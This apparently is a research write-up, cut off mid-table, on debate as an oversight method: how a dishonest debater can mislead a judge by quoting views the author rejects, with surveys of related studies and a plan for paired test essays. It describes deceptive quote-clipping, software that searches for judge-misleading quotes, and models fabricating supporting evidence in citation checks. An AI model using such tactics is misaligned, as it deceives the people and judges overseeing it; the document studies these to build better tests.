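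Letting honest debaters extend an opponent's quote without counting the added text towards their own limit would help when the author rejects the view further on, provided that they could add a later passage as well as the next few words. It would also remove the disadvantage of needing 72 characters to answer 36. Honest debaters used their own limit to extend a quote in "Stalemate in Space" and "Jupiter's Joke", and the judge moved towards the correct answer both times. Current instructions may discourage this. Khan and colleagues tell debaters that there is "no advantage to repeating quotes", which is sensible advice against padding but could deter a debater from quoting the opponent's line again with its context. US federal courts have a comparable rule: when one side introduces part of a statement, the other can require the rest if fairness demands it.

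If debaters had to say who holds each quoted view, a dishonest debater could still answer "the author". But that would be the kind of false statement that judges usually punished in Michael and colleagues' debates, and the opponent could disprove it by quoting the passage where the author rejects the view. However, honest debaters also misread texts, and a judge may punish an innocent mistake as a lie.

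The easiest change would be to require judges to say whether the author agrees with the quotes that decide the case, and which quoted words show this. Kenton and colleagues already prompt model judges to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments, and this question could be added to that prompt. Judges should have to identify the words because otherwise they may simply repeat what the more persuasive debater said. But the question could make judges too suspicious. An author's sincere statement often has no words nearby to prove that it is sincere, so a judge who demands such words may reject good evidence from the honest side.

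## How well people and models track who holds a view in other tasks

None of the debate experiments measured how often a judge mistakes a view the author rejects for the author's own. Researchers have measured related mistakes in other tasks, such as reading a clipped quote or checking a legal citation. Most of these tasks have no opponent who could object, and in some the reader has the source text. The results can therefore show how prone people and models are to the mistake, but not how often it would decide a debate.

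### Quotes out of context

The journalist Milton Mayer coined the word "contextomy" for cutting a quote away from the words that make its meaning clear. He was describing the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, which printed shortened passages from the Talmud that seemed to advocate greed and murder. Film advertisements contain milder cases. One for the 1995 thriller *Se7en* quoted the critic Owen Gleiberman's phrase "a small masterpiece", but he had used it only for the opening credits and gave the film a B−.

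The quote check used in debates would pass Gleiberman's phrase but catch some other cases. *Vanity Fair* called the television series *Lost* the most "confusing, asinine, ridiculous—yet somehow addictively awesome" show of all time. The show's promoters cut the insults from the middle of the sentence, so their version would fail a word-for-word match.

In *Quoted Out of Context* (2005), communication researcher Matthew McGlone found that the false impression left by such a quote can linger even after people see the original context. This could weaken an honest debater's main remedy, which is to show the judge the missing words. However, a lingering impression need not change the verdict. A judge whose confidence in the wrong answer drops from 80% to 40% may still be giving the misleading quote too much weight, but now chooses correctly.

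Similarly, people who read a mistaken news report about the cause of an event keep using it in their reasoning after a correction, as *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016) explains. Its two experiments compared reports that state a false cause with reports that only imply one. Reynolds (2020) writes in *Why Does Misinformation Persist?* that implied misinformation seems harder to correct, though researchers can still only speculate about why.

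A quote of a view the author rejects misleads by implication. A judge who reads "rent control empties a city of flats" has to infer that the author believes it. If implied claims are harder to correct than explicit ones, quoting the author's rejection may work less well than refuting an outright lie. But a dishonest debater normally also claims explicitly that the author opposes rent control, and the honest debater can refute that claim directly.

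The evidence is weaker when people form an impression of a person, as McGlone's readers did. In *Did he or didn't he?*, Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues report three experiments on whether a retracted accusation still affects what people think of someone. In one, 300 people in the United States read about a man called John. Some read that he had kicked his dog hard in the head, and some of those also read a retraction. All then rated John from −50 (extremely positive) to 50 (extremely negative).

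The three experiments gave mixed results. An earlier study had found no lasting influence in four experiments, though Mickelberg and colleagues suspected that its way of measuring impressions had missed one. In a retraction, people are also told that John did not kick the dog, whereas restored context leaves the quoted words in place and changes their meaning. An honest debater cannot get a verified quote withdrawn, so the judge may find it harder to set aside than a retracted claim.

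People also lose track of where they learned something. Mirny and Spiller (2025) surveyed 98 people online, and 93 said they had at some point forgotten the source of a piece of information. About half of those 93 said that remembering the source had been at least moderately important. Even knowing the source does not always stop people from repeating an error. Elizabeth Marsh and colleagues found that people who read stories containing errors, such as a wrong capital for Russia, repeated them on later tests more often than people who read versions without the errors.

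Forgetting who holds a view is probably a small problem in debate, because transcripts are short and the judge can reread them before deciding. A judge who mistakes a critic's view for the author's was usually never told whose view it was.

### Legal citations to the wrong page

A lawyer who cites a court decision often gives the exact page that supports the claim. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models notice when the cited page does not support the claim. Verma took about 2,000 citations from US court opinions and about 750 from legal briefs, then made some of them wrong. The errors ranged from the easiest, which replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, to the hardest, which changed only the page number.

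Verma tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, one of them in two settings. Each model received the paragraph containing the claim and the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to decide whether the citation supported the claim and explain why. The table shows the range from the worst to the best.

| Type of citation | Flagged in court opinions | Flagged in legal briefs |
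|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Right case, wrong page | 37–61% | 52–83% |
| Correct citation, flagged by mistake | 4–44% | 5–52% |

The models that caught the most errors weren't always the most useful, because some also rejected many correct citations. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but rejected 35% of the correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% of the wrong pages and rejected 4% of the correct citations. GPT-5.4, given time to reason, caught 60% and rejected 13%. Stronger models released since then may do better.

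Some of the "wrong" pages may support the claim, since courts often repeat themselves. Three legal analysts checked a sample, and their labels matched Verma's 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Mislabeled pages would make the models look somewhat worse than they are, but cannot explain why the models missed around half of the wrong pages in court opinions.

Verma's reading of GPT-5's mistakes suggests that it treated a shared topic as support, since pages from the same case usually concern the same dispute. GPT-5 also invented evidence. One paragraph quoted a rule that courts must analyze statements in context, but the altered citation led to a page about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and gave a supporting quote that was not on the page. In about two thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly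 says" something that the page does not contain.

Most of the paragraphs with wrong page numbers quoted the cited case directly. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A simple text search would have caught these errors, and the debate experiments already use one to check quotes. That check therefore removes much of the difficulty in Verma's test.

Topic matching would still be a problem in debate, because a quote of a view the author rejects is always on topic. The sentence about rent control emptying a city of flats comes from an essay on rent control and bears directly on the question. A judge who checks only whether the quote is real and relevant will accept it.

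One of GPT-5's mistakes involves a dissent. In *United States v. Seckinger*, the US Supreme Court discussed the rule that an unclear contract should be read against the party that drafted it. Verma changed a citation for this rule to point to pages of the dissent that do not state it. GPT-5 was given the text of the dissent, but it accepted the citation and wrote that the passage reflected the rule. It both treated the dissent as authority for the court's position and misreported what the dissent said. A single case cannot show how common either error is.

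Verma also built two small sets of citations from cases in which a court explains why an earlier decision does not apply, or criticizes its reasoning. Each set had between 33 and 37 altered citations, which pointed to the earlier decision instead of the one that discussed it. Every model caught a larger share of these errors (68% to 100%) than of wrong page numbers in court opinions, although Verma suggests that models may find these errors harder to catch.

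False alarms varied widely, though. GPT-4o rejected about three quarters of the correct citations in these sets, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none. The sets test whether a model notices that the wrong case has been cited. A model can do that without working out that one court disagreed with another, so the sets don't closely match rejected-view quotes.

### Rumours stored as facts

Some AI systems store notes from their conversations, called memories, and consult them later. A note can keep a claim but lose the words that showed who made it. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". If the system records as fact that Alice is now an administrator, it may later give her access to files she should not see.

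A dishonest debater can lose the same words without rewriting anything, by choosing where the quote starts and stops.

Kwon built a program that compares each memory with its source and looks for lost words of this kind, mostly using word lists. As an alternative, Kwon also showed a model both texts and asked whether the memory would mislead a later reader. One test used 44 memories written by an AI system, 20 of which a human labeller considered misleading. Another used 46 examples with deliberately unusual wording, 26 of which were misleading.

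| Checker | Found among 20 misleading real memories | Found among 26 misleading examples with unusual wording |
|---|---|---|
| Kwon's program | 95% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | Not reported |

Haiku 4.5 missed 14 of the 20 misleading real memories but only about 2 of the 26 unusual examples. It raised no false alarms in either test. Kwon's program found 19 of the 20 misleading real memories, but about a quarter of the real memories it flagged were not misleading.

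When Haiku approved a misleading memory, it explained that the memory captured the "core fact" or preserved the key information. It had checked whether the memory kept the claim and overlooked that the source was missing. It did better when the original text had an obvious marker such as "rumor has it". Sonnet 5, a larger model, found more of the misleading memories but still missed half.

The results on real memories are probably the better guide to how a debate judge would do, because a dishonest debater would leave out conspicuous phrases like "rumor has it" and quote a sentence that sounds like the author's own view. But Haiku could see the original text, which the judge can't, and it still missed most of the problems.

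The 70% miss rate is an unreliable estimate. Kwon was the only labeller, and on a separate set of memories taken from business emails, Kwon's second round of labels agreed with the first only 70% of the time. Kwon also tried only one wording of the question, and a model asked specifically whether the memory had lost its source might have done much better.

Kwon classified 20 misleading memories from conversations full of hearsay, and only 11 had lost an attribution, an expression of doubt, a negation or a limit on the claim. In the other 9, the system had got the claim itself wrong. If these are the same 20 memories that Haiku judged, between 5 and 11 of its 14 misses were of the first kind.

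The problem was much rarer in ordinary business email, where only 2 of 29 bad memories had lost such words. Most of the others contained claims that the source did not support. In one email, someone asked Lynn and Steve whether the logistics department could produce a report, and the system recorded that Lynn works with Steve in logistics. So how often a reader loses track of who holds a view depends heavily on how often the text reports other people's views.

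Kwon also tested whether a model can spot attribution in a single sentence. The model had to quote the words that showed the attribution, and the program discarded any answer whose quoted words were not in the sentence. On 200 sentences with expert labels, the model found 60% of the attributions and the word list found 45%. When either reported an attribution, it was right more than 80% of the time. Researchers running debate experiments could use the same quotation check when they ask a judge which words show that the author agrees.

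### Whose belief a sentence reports

Murzaku and Rambow tested models directly on who believes what. They used FactBank, a collection of news text in which experts had labelled the events in each sentence and how committed the author and any quoted sources are to each event being real. In their example about Trurit's routers, a model has to label the company's commitment and the reporter's separately.

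Among seven models from 2024 and early 2025, the best F1 score was 78.9 out of 100 for identifying the author's beliefs but only 25.3 for identifying the beliefs of people or organizations the author cites. The F1 score combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the correct answers that it finds.

For the second figure, a model got credit only if it identified the right event, source and degree of belief, so the figure doesn't mean that models misattribute three quarters of all views. Many answers failed for reasons that matter little in debate. Murzaku and Rambow counted 77 missed events and 73 events it should not have labelled among the errors of DeepSeek R1, the best model on cited sources.

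The most common error was choosing the wrong source, which happened 123 times out of 326. R1 often attributed a belief to the author when it belonged to someone the author cites. A judge makes the same mistake by taking a quote of a view the author rejects as the author's own, though R1 made it when it could see the whole sentence. The sentences in FactBank rarely belong to a long argument, so the test shows little about cases where the words marking who holds a view are pages away.

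### Beliefs that the model disagrees with

A model may also confuse what someone believes with what is true. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave models statements such as "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The correct answer is always yes. The questions came from KaBLE, the benchmark in *Belief in the Machine* (2024), and covered 500 true and 500 false claims.

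The ten models, all with publicly available weights, often refused to confirm a belief that was false. With the word "believe", they were 28 percentage points less accurate on false claims than on true ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember". With "I seriously doubt", the models were instead less accurate on true claims.

Nguyen and Salim found that models often checked whether the claim was true instead of answering the question. In a sample of their written reasoning, the models mainly checked facts in 43% of answers. On false claims, those answers were correct 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. To test whether fact-checking caused the errors, Nguyen and Salim added an instruction not to do it.

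| What the user says | Claim | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I believe", "I think", "I suppose" or "I am certain" | False | 48% | 81% |
| "I vaguely remember" | False | 33% | 62% |
| "I seriously doubt" | False | 69% | 81% |
| "I seriously doubt" | True | 54% | 78% |

An instruction that required fact-checking made the models less accurate on false claims with every phrase tested. So the models could usually report the belief, but often answered a different question. Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing the models' attention to the claim as they wrote their answers. This raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% in one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the other nine models improved little or inconsistently.

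The last row of the table most closely resembles a rejected-view quote, because the user doubts something true, just as an essayist may reject a view that the judge holds. Models recognized the doubt barely more than half the time, even though the user had stated it one sentence earlier. If a model judge already believes that rent control reduces the number of flats, it may too easily accept that the author believes it too. When the honest debater quotes "Yet this is wrong", the judge may start to assess whether the author is right instead of answering the question.

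Judges could hardly make this error in the debates about science fiction stories, since they have no prior opinion about why Pashkov sold small arms to Cubans. But argumentative essays are often about questions judges already have opinions on.

Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading closed models, and their questions are very short. KaBLE also has tasks that resemble debate more closely, in which a model must work out whether a belief belongs to James or to Mary. A debate judge must similarly decide whether a belief belongs to the author or to the critics, but often without seeing the words that attribute it.

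### From these tasks to a debate judge

The legal and memory tests are more relevant to the honest debater than to the judge, because the honest debater can read the source and the judge cannot. An honest debater who only checks that an opponent's quote is real and on topic could miss that the author rejects the view it states. But honest debaters will probably notice more than the models in Verma's and Kwon's tests did, because debaters have a reason to look for faults, while those models had no side to defend.

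A judge who can see only the quotes is closer to McGlone's readers, who saw the clipped quote before its context. Unlike those readers, debate judges know that one of the two debaters is defending a wrong answer, so they may be more suspicious than someone who reads "a small masterpiece" on a film poster.

Each of these studies measures a different mistake, so they don't give a single rate for how often a judge would be misled by a quote of a view the author rejects. That rate greatly affects how many verdicts are wrong. Suppose the honest debater successfully corrects 61% of such quotes, as in the invented mixture of easy and hard texts used earlier, and the judge always reaches the right answer after a correction. If 30% of the uncorrected quotes mislead the judge, about 12% of verdicts will be wrong. If 70% of them do, about 27% of verdicts will be wrong.

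Telling the judge to consider whose view a quote expresses might lower the rate, since instructions helped in both Nguyen and Salim's test and Verma's. But in Verma's test, they also made models reject more correct citations. When told to check the page itself for support, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages in court opinions and wrongly rejected only 1 point more of the correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 19 points more but wrongly rejected 25 points more. A judge that reacted like Gemini 2.5 Flash would reject more of the dishonest debater's quotes, but also many of the honest debater's.

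## Choosing texts and writing test questions

A judge who distrusts every quote would do well on a test where the most persuasive quote in each text states a view the author rejects. A fair test set therefore also needs matching texts in which the same words state the author's own view.

### Which texts to use

A suitable text makes its author's position clear, is free to use, and is too long for the debaters to read out to the judge. The models that act as judges shouldn't have seen it before. No kind of writing fully meets all four criteria.

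| Kind of text | How clearly the author rejects a view | Availability | Familiarity to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion essays | Usually clearly, though some authors take no firm side | Large archives and a steady supply of new essays | High for old essays, low for new ones |
| QuALITY's magazine articles | Varies from article to article | 66 articles with 1,156 questions | Probably high |
| Philosophical objections and replies | Very clearly, often under a heading | Classics are free, recent work often isn't | High for classics |
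| Scientific discussions of rival hypotheses | Often cautiously, and far from where the hypothesis appears | Many free papers | Low for new papers, but a model may know which hypothesis won |
| Court judgments | Clearly for the parties' arguments, less so for earlier cases | Many courts publish them free | Low for new judgments |

Opinion essays are the best general source. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,039 short essays from Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series, and 448 longer replies from forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. In the *Times* debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the essays took a strong position. But a model assigned these labels, and a researcher who checked 20 essays agreed with it on only 14, so people should confirm each author's position.

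The *Times* essays are also too short, with a median of 352 words, or roughly 2,100 characters. Under the limits in Michael and colleagues' debates, two debaters could quote all of a median-length essay in a little over four rounds. The *Boston Review* replies have a median of 1,150 words, which would take about 14 rounds.

Room for Debate ended in 2018, so current models may have trained on all of it. Kim and colleagues also used six *Boston Review* forums from May 2025 to February 2026, which were published too late to be in the training data of three of their five models. A test of newer judges needs more recent essays, or essays commissioned for the test and kept unpublished.

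Having a model write the essays would be cheaper, but Kim and colleagues found that model-written essays tend to open with the author's claim, then support it and end with a proposal. People's essays vary more. In a test set written by models, a judge could often guess from a quote's position in the text whose view it states.

Court judgments are the best source of clearly labelled disagreement. For *It Depends on the Task* (2026), two legal experts marked which parts of Dutch decisions give the parties' positions and procedural steps, the facts, the court's reasoning and its ruling. They reached an average agreement of 0.871, where 1 is complete agreement, but only after eleven rounds of practice and revised guidelines. *MARRO* (2025) reports notable disagreement between experts over which sentences in Indian and UK judgments discuss precedents and which give the court's reasons. The safest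 choice is therefore an argument that one party makes and the court dismisses. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) lists several more collections with similar labels, including one for the US Supreme Court, that could help researchers find such arguments.

Philosophers often set out objections before answering them. In the *Summa Theologica*, Thomas Aquinas begins his discussion of God's existence with the words "It seems that God does not exist". Aquinas clearly rejects this view, but a model can get that from its training data without the debate. Darwin's sentence about the eye has the same problem. Famous passages can show readers what a misleading quote looks like, but a judge's correct answer about one may come from memory.

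Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, searched the web for questions from 12 widely used tests. They found 47% of the questions in one of the tests, TruthfulQA, and models tended to score higher on questions that were online. Their check flags a question only if it appears with its answer, and ignores pages that merely contain the relevant knowledge. This check would be too lenient for a study of quote-verified debate, because a copy of the essay is enough to reveal the author's view. Researchers could also show each judge model the quote and ask who wrote it and what else the author says.

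### Existing datasets as raw material

Researchers have already labelled many argumentative texts for other purposes. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 33 datasets into 46 tasks, such as deciding whether one statement supports or attacks another. None of the tasks involves deciding from a whole text whether its author holds a quoted view. But the labels can help find candidate quotes, since a statement that the author attacks is often a view the author rejects.

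The short essays that Peldszus and Stede studied are good practice material because each states its central claim and considers at least one objection, according to *A Joint Framework for Argumentative Text Analysis Incorporating Domain Knowledge* (2017). But they are far too short for a test in which the text is hidden from the judge, and not every attack in them rejects a view. A rebuttal attacks a claim, while an undercut attacks the step from a reason to a claim, so an author who undercuts an objection may still believe it. *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) counts 84 rebuttals and 49 undercuts in 89 of the essays.

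*Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) describes a set of essays that were not written for an experiment, so the share of attacks is more realistic. Annotators' agreement on which statements support or attack others was 0.8.

The labels in *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016) come closest to what the test needs. In 340 comments, forum posts, blog posts and articles about education, annotators marked each opposing view as a "rebuttal" and the author's answer to it as a "refutation". Agreement between annotators was only 0.08 for rebuttals and 0.17 for refutations. When one annotator marked words as a refutation, another left the same words unlabelled about 40% of the time. Researchers could use these labels to find passages but would have to label the passages again themselves.

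### Marking the rejected view

For each candidate, an annotator reads the whole text and records the exact words that state the rejected view, the rejection marker, and the number of words between them. The annotator also classifies the marker as inside the sentence that states the view, next to that sentence, further away, or not explicit.

One forum post in the education dataset says that some people consider those "educated in the public schools" to be "less educated", then answers, "well I actually think it would be in the reverse". The answer is the rejection marker, and its distance is zero because it immediately follows the view. The post introduces the view with "Some mentioned that", which a debater would probably leave out. The annotator should record these words separately because they attribute the view to other people without rejecting it.

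Two annotators should mark every text independently and compare results, because the low agreement on the forum posts shows that people often disagree about where an objection ends and its answer begins. They should also mark the sentences where the author states the opposite view. The honest debater will need these sentences, and a text without any may be too hard to argue about fairly.

### Writing the question and confirming the answer

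Each question should be about what the author thinks, as in "Does the author think that rent control reduces the number of flats?" If it were only about whether rent control reduces the number of flats, a judge could answer from general knowledge. One of the two answers should match the author's position and the other the view the author rejects, and both should be similar in length and tone.

The question must also match the quote closely. An author who denies that rent control empties a city may still believe it removes a few flats. If the question is about a small reduction and the quote is about an empty city, both answers could be defensible.

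Next, people who have read the full text answer the question without knowing which sentence the researchers plan to quote. For QuALITY, Pang and colleagues relied on the majority of such readers and kept 88.4% of 7,620 questions. Khan and colleagues required unanimity, which suits this test better because a judge's "mistake" on a disputed question may just be a reasonable reading of the text.

Requiring all readers to agree on a text would discard some clear texts along with the unclear ones. If each of five readers misreads a perfectly clear text 3% of the time, about 14% of such texts will be misread by at least one reader. The rule would also remove many ironic essays and partial concessions, where readers disagree most. The remaining items would be mostly fairly clear rejections, so judges' error rate on them would probably understate how often judges go wrong in general. Researchers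 should publish the number of discarded items of each form so that others can see which kinds are missing.

### Finding the winning quote

A quote that looks misleading to a researcher may not mislead anyone else, so a winning quote is better defined by its effect. A quote wins if most judges choose the wrong answer when they see only the quote, the question and the two answers. The same judges, or similar ones, should also answer without the quote. If most of them choose the wrong answer even then, the question is misleading them and the quote may be adding nothing.

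*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) uses a related measure. It pairs a paragraph with others that support the opposite answer, and scores it by how often a model agrees with it. It tries each pair in both orders because models are sensitive to order. Showing the quote alone is simpler, since the result doesn't depend on which opposing quote the researchers choose. They should still present the two answers in both orders.

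Software can search for winning quotes. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built programs that picked sentences from a passage to persuade a reader of a given answer. The simplest version tried every sentence. It showed each one to a judge model in place of the passage and kept the sentence *s* with the highest value of

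p(assigned answer | *s*, question, answer options).

Another version learned to predict this effect instead of measuring it each time. Both versions could only choose sentences, not write them.

Perez and colleagues then showed people the chosen sentences. The questions came from English exams for Chinese students and had four options each. Without any sentence, people chose a given wrong answer 15.8% of the time. With one sentence picked by the most persuasive program, they chose it 31.1% of the time, slightly more often than with a sentence picked by a human (30.4%). Correct answers were easier to support, and the rate at which people chose them rose from 52.5% to 74.6%.

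A single genuine sentence made a wrong answer about twice as popular, but it still failed more than two thirds of the time. Most passages probably don't contain a convincing quote for every wrong answer, though essays that state the wrong answer outright should contain more.

A program can test every sentence in a 50-sentence essay by asking a judge model 50 questions, one per sentence. A debater may begin or end a quote anywhere, so the program can then test shorter quotes from the most persuasive sentences. This too takes little compute, because a 20-word sentence contains only 210 possible quotes. The program will also find quotes that mislead in other ways, such as one-sided selections of the author's real views, so researchers should keep only quotes that the annotators marked as stating a rejected view.

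A quote can seem to mislead judges purely by chance. If 20 judges guess at random between two answers, at least 15 of them will choose the wrong one about 2% of the time. A search through 50 quotes that have no effect would therefore produce about one false positive on average. Testing the best candidates again with a new group of judges removes most false positives.

The judges that select the quotes should also be different from the judges in the final test. Perez and colleagues found that each program's sentences worked best on the model the program had aimed to persuade. If the same model selects the quotes and takes the test, the test set will favor quotes that exploit that model's particular weaknesses and will overstate its error rate. A selection panel could include both people and models from several developers. This wouldn't remove the problem entirely, because models trained on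 similar data may share weaknesses.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) advise against choosing test items by watching a model's output, since this biases the items towards that model's failures. A reasonable compromise is to write all the items before any judge sees them and keep every item, even if its quote doesn't win. Researchers can then report results for the whole set and for the winning quotes separately.

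### Why the texts should come in pairs

If the test contained only rejected-view quotes, a judge could get a perfect score by always assuming that the author disagrees with the quote. Paired texts prevent this. Each pair is two versions of a passage that share a sentence, which the author endorses in one version and rejects in the other. Both versions have the same question and answer choices, but the correct answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other.

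A judge who sees only the shared sentence will average 50% on each pair. Let *p* be the probability that the judge answers "yes" after seeing the question, the answers and the shared sentence. All of these are the same for both versions, so *p* must be the same too. The judge is right with probability *p* on the endorsed version and 1 − *p* on the rejected version. The average is

(*p* + (1 − *p*)) / 2 = 1/2.

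This holds however clever, gullible or suspicious the judge is. Suppose 80% of judges take the shared sentence at face value. Judges will then be right 80% of the time on endorsed versions and 20% of the time on rejected ones. Their average accuracy is still 50%, even though the quote misleads most of them on the rejected versions. If judges answer partly at random, the result in a small sample may differ from 50% by chance.

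Now suppose that the judge also sees a debate, which can differ between the two versions. Let *p*ₑ be the probability of "yes" for the endorsed version and *p*ᵣ the probability for the rejected one. Average accuracy becomes

(*p*ₑ + 1 − *p*ᵣ) / 2 = 1/2 + (*p*ₑ − *p*ᵣ) / 2.

Accuracy rises above 50% only if the debate, or some added context, makes the judge say "yes" more often when the author holds the view than when the author rejects it. A warning that makes the judge equally suspicious of both versions lowers *p*ₑ and *p*ᵣ by the same amount, so accuracy doesn't change.

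Pairs also partly protect against judges answering from memory. A judge who relies only on memory of the original essay will give the original author's answer to both versions and get one wrong.

However, a gain over 50% doesn't show that judges benefited from better quotes. A model defending a wrong answer may sound unsure, and the judge may notice. Checking this requires reading some of the debates.

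Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, showed how much this kind of mirroring can affect scores. Their task gives a reason and a claim and asks which of two assumptions connects them. For example, the reason "People can choose not to use Google" supports the claim that Google isn't a harmful monopoly only if other search engines don't redirect to Google. BERT, an early language model, reached 77% in its best run, close to the 80% average for untrained people. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the opposite claim, which made the other assumption correct. BERT's best result fell to 53%, and its average to 50%.

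BERT had been relying on word patterns. In the original dataset, when only one of the two assumptions contained "not", that one was correct 61% of the time. BERT could get 71% right even without seeing the reason and the claim. In the mirrored set, each assumption is correct once and wrong once, so its wording doesn't help predict whether it is correct.

### A worked pair

The following invented passage contains a view that its author rejects:

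> Harnley votes next month on whether to replace its ferry with a bridge, and the shopkeepers on the quay have put posters in their windows. A bridge would close half the shops in Harnley within five years. Anyone who believes that should visit Orrin, which got a bridge in 2011. Since then two shops have closed there and nine have opened. The shopkeepers are wrong to worry, and Harnley should vote for the bridge.

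In the other version, the author endorses the same view:

> Harnley votes next month on whether to replace its ferry with a bridge, and the shopkeepers on the quay have put posters in their windows. A bridge would close half the shops in Harnley within five years. Anyone who doubts that should visit Orrin, which got a bridge in 2011. Since then nine shops have closed there and two have opened. The shopkeepers are right to worry, and Harnley should vote against the bridge.

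The question for both versions is "Does the author think that a bridge would close half the shops in Harnley within five years?", and the answers are "Yes" and "No". The second sentence is the same in both. Only five words differ between the versions, and two of those differences come from swapping "two" and "nine". Harnley doesn't exist, so no judge can know the answer in advance.

In the first version, the dishonest debater argues for "Yes" and quotes "A bridge would close half the shops in Harnley within five years." The quote passes the check. The honest debater could reply:

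> My opponent's quote stops one sentence too early. The text continues, "Anyone who believes that should visit Orrin". The author then says that more shops have opened in Orrin than closed, and concludes, "The shopkeepers are wrong to worry".

If the honest debater also repeats the shared sentence, the quotes total 142 characters, within a limit of 250. The judge can then see both the claim and the author's answer to it.

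In the second version, the honest debater argues for "Yes" and quotes the shared sentence. The dishonest debater might reply that the sentence only repeats what the shopkeepers' posters say, and quote the words about the posters as evidence. A judge who has learned to distrust confident quotes may believe that reply. The honest debater can answer with "Anyone who doubts that should visit Orrin" and "The shopkeepers are right to worry".

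These passages are only 74 words long, so the debaters could soon quote all of them. A real test item would place each one inside an essay of at least 1,000 words. The rest of the essay would be the same for both passages and compatible with both positions. It could discuss the ferry's history or the cost of the bridge, for example. Researchers could make a harder pair by moving everything after the shared sentence to the end of the essay and changing "that" to "that half the shops would close". This would barely change the wording, but it would increase the distance between the shared sentence and the marker from zero to several hundred words.

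### Edited pairs and natural texts

Researchers can make pairs by editing published essays. Gardner and colleagues did something similar for ten existing datasets, with experts making small edits to test items that usually changed the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the new items than on the originals. For many of the datasets, about a week of one person's work produced roughly 1,000 items. Essays would take much longer, because an editor who reverses the author's position has to find every other sentence that depends on it.

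Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's designers make these edits themselves, since they best understand what it is meant to test. For paired texts, half of the original essays should reject the view in question and half should endorse it. If all the originals rejected it, every endorsing version would be an edited text, and an awkward sentence could give away the answer.

Natural texts avoid awkward edits and show how authors really reject views, but natural pairs are difficult to find. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used 1,826 pairs in which one text makes a hateful or false statement and another replies to it. In one pair, a post calls a COVID vaccine "an experimental gene therapy" and the reply says this is inaccurate. GPT-4 wrongly treated the reply as making the harmful statement in 20% of the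 hate speech cases and 23% of the misinformation cases, though newer models may do better.

These pairs show that the same words can appear naturally on both sides of an argument, but their longest shared run averages only 3.44 words, which is usually too short for a persuasive quote. The two texts in each pair also differ in author, tone and length, any of which could help a judge tell them apart. The 50% result still holds for a judge who sees only the shared words, but if a judge who sees more does better, it's harder to say why.

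Edited pairs should therefore provide the main measurement, and a separate set of unedited essays should be used to check whether the results carry over. The unedited set should include quotes of views the author endorses and quotes of views the author rejects. If judges do much better on the edited texts, the edits may be making rejections unusually easy to spot. Good results on either set would still be limited evidence. As Gardner and colleagues point out about their own edited items, failure shows that a model lacks an ability, but success on a limited sample can't prove that the model has it.

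### Shortcuts to remove

Some questions are easy to answer without the text. With only the questions and answer options, the best model that Pang and colleagues tested got 43.3% of QuALITY's questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. Reasoning models can even infer a question from its answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) tested models on exam questions with only the options shown. When they succeeded on one set of science questions, they had correctly guessed the hidden question 83% of the time. Inferring the question may be a legitimate use of knowledge in a science exam, but in this test the judge is supposed to depend on the debate.

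Pairing keeps the average score of judges without the text at 50%, but if every judge assumes that no author could hold a certain view, even a very persuasive quote won't change the verdict. Researchers should ask several judges each question without the text and rewrite any question that nearly all of them answer the same way.

The wording of a question can also reveal which view the author rejects. Asking "Does the author accept the claim that a bridge would close half the shops?" suggests that the author doesn't, so a neutral verb such as "think" is safer. A wrong answer that sounds more extreme than the correct one gives a similar hint. People who haven't read the text can check whether either answer stands out.

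Judges could also take the shortcut of picking the more plausible answer, which would usually be right because essayists often argue against views that most readers already reject. The test set should therefore include essays whose authors reject popular views, and some whose authors reject true ones. To balance the set, researchers can ask people who haven't seen the texts to rate how plausible each view is before the test. Balance matters most for the unedited essays, which have no opposite version to cancel the advantage of picking the plausible answer.

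Fixing one flaw in a test question can introduce another. Balepur and colleagues examined a revised version of a popular knowledge test, for which a model had written more wrong answers to make the questions harder. Scores fell as intended, but some of the new answers were implausible, and some questions now had more than one correct answer. Whenever researchers change a passage, question or answer, new readers should therefore confirm the correct answer from the full text again.

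## Running the test and scoring the judge

Once the paired texts and their winning quotes are ready, the next step is to test how judges respond to those quotes in a debate. The examples below again use the invented essay about a bridge in Harnley.

### Seven conditions

| Condition | What the judge sees besides the question and answers | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | Nothing | Prior opinion, memory of the text, and hints in the wording |
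| Quote alone | The shared sentence | The pull of the quote, compared with question only |
| Quote in context | The shared sentence and one sentence on each side | The help that a nearby rejection marker gives, compared with quote alone |
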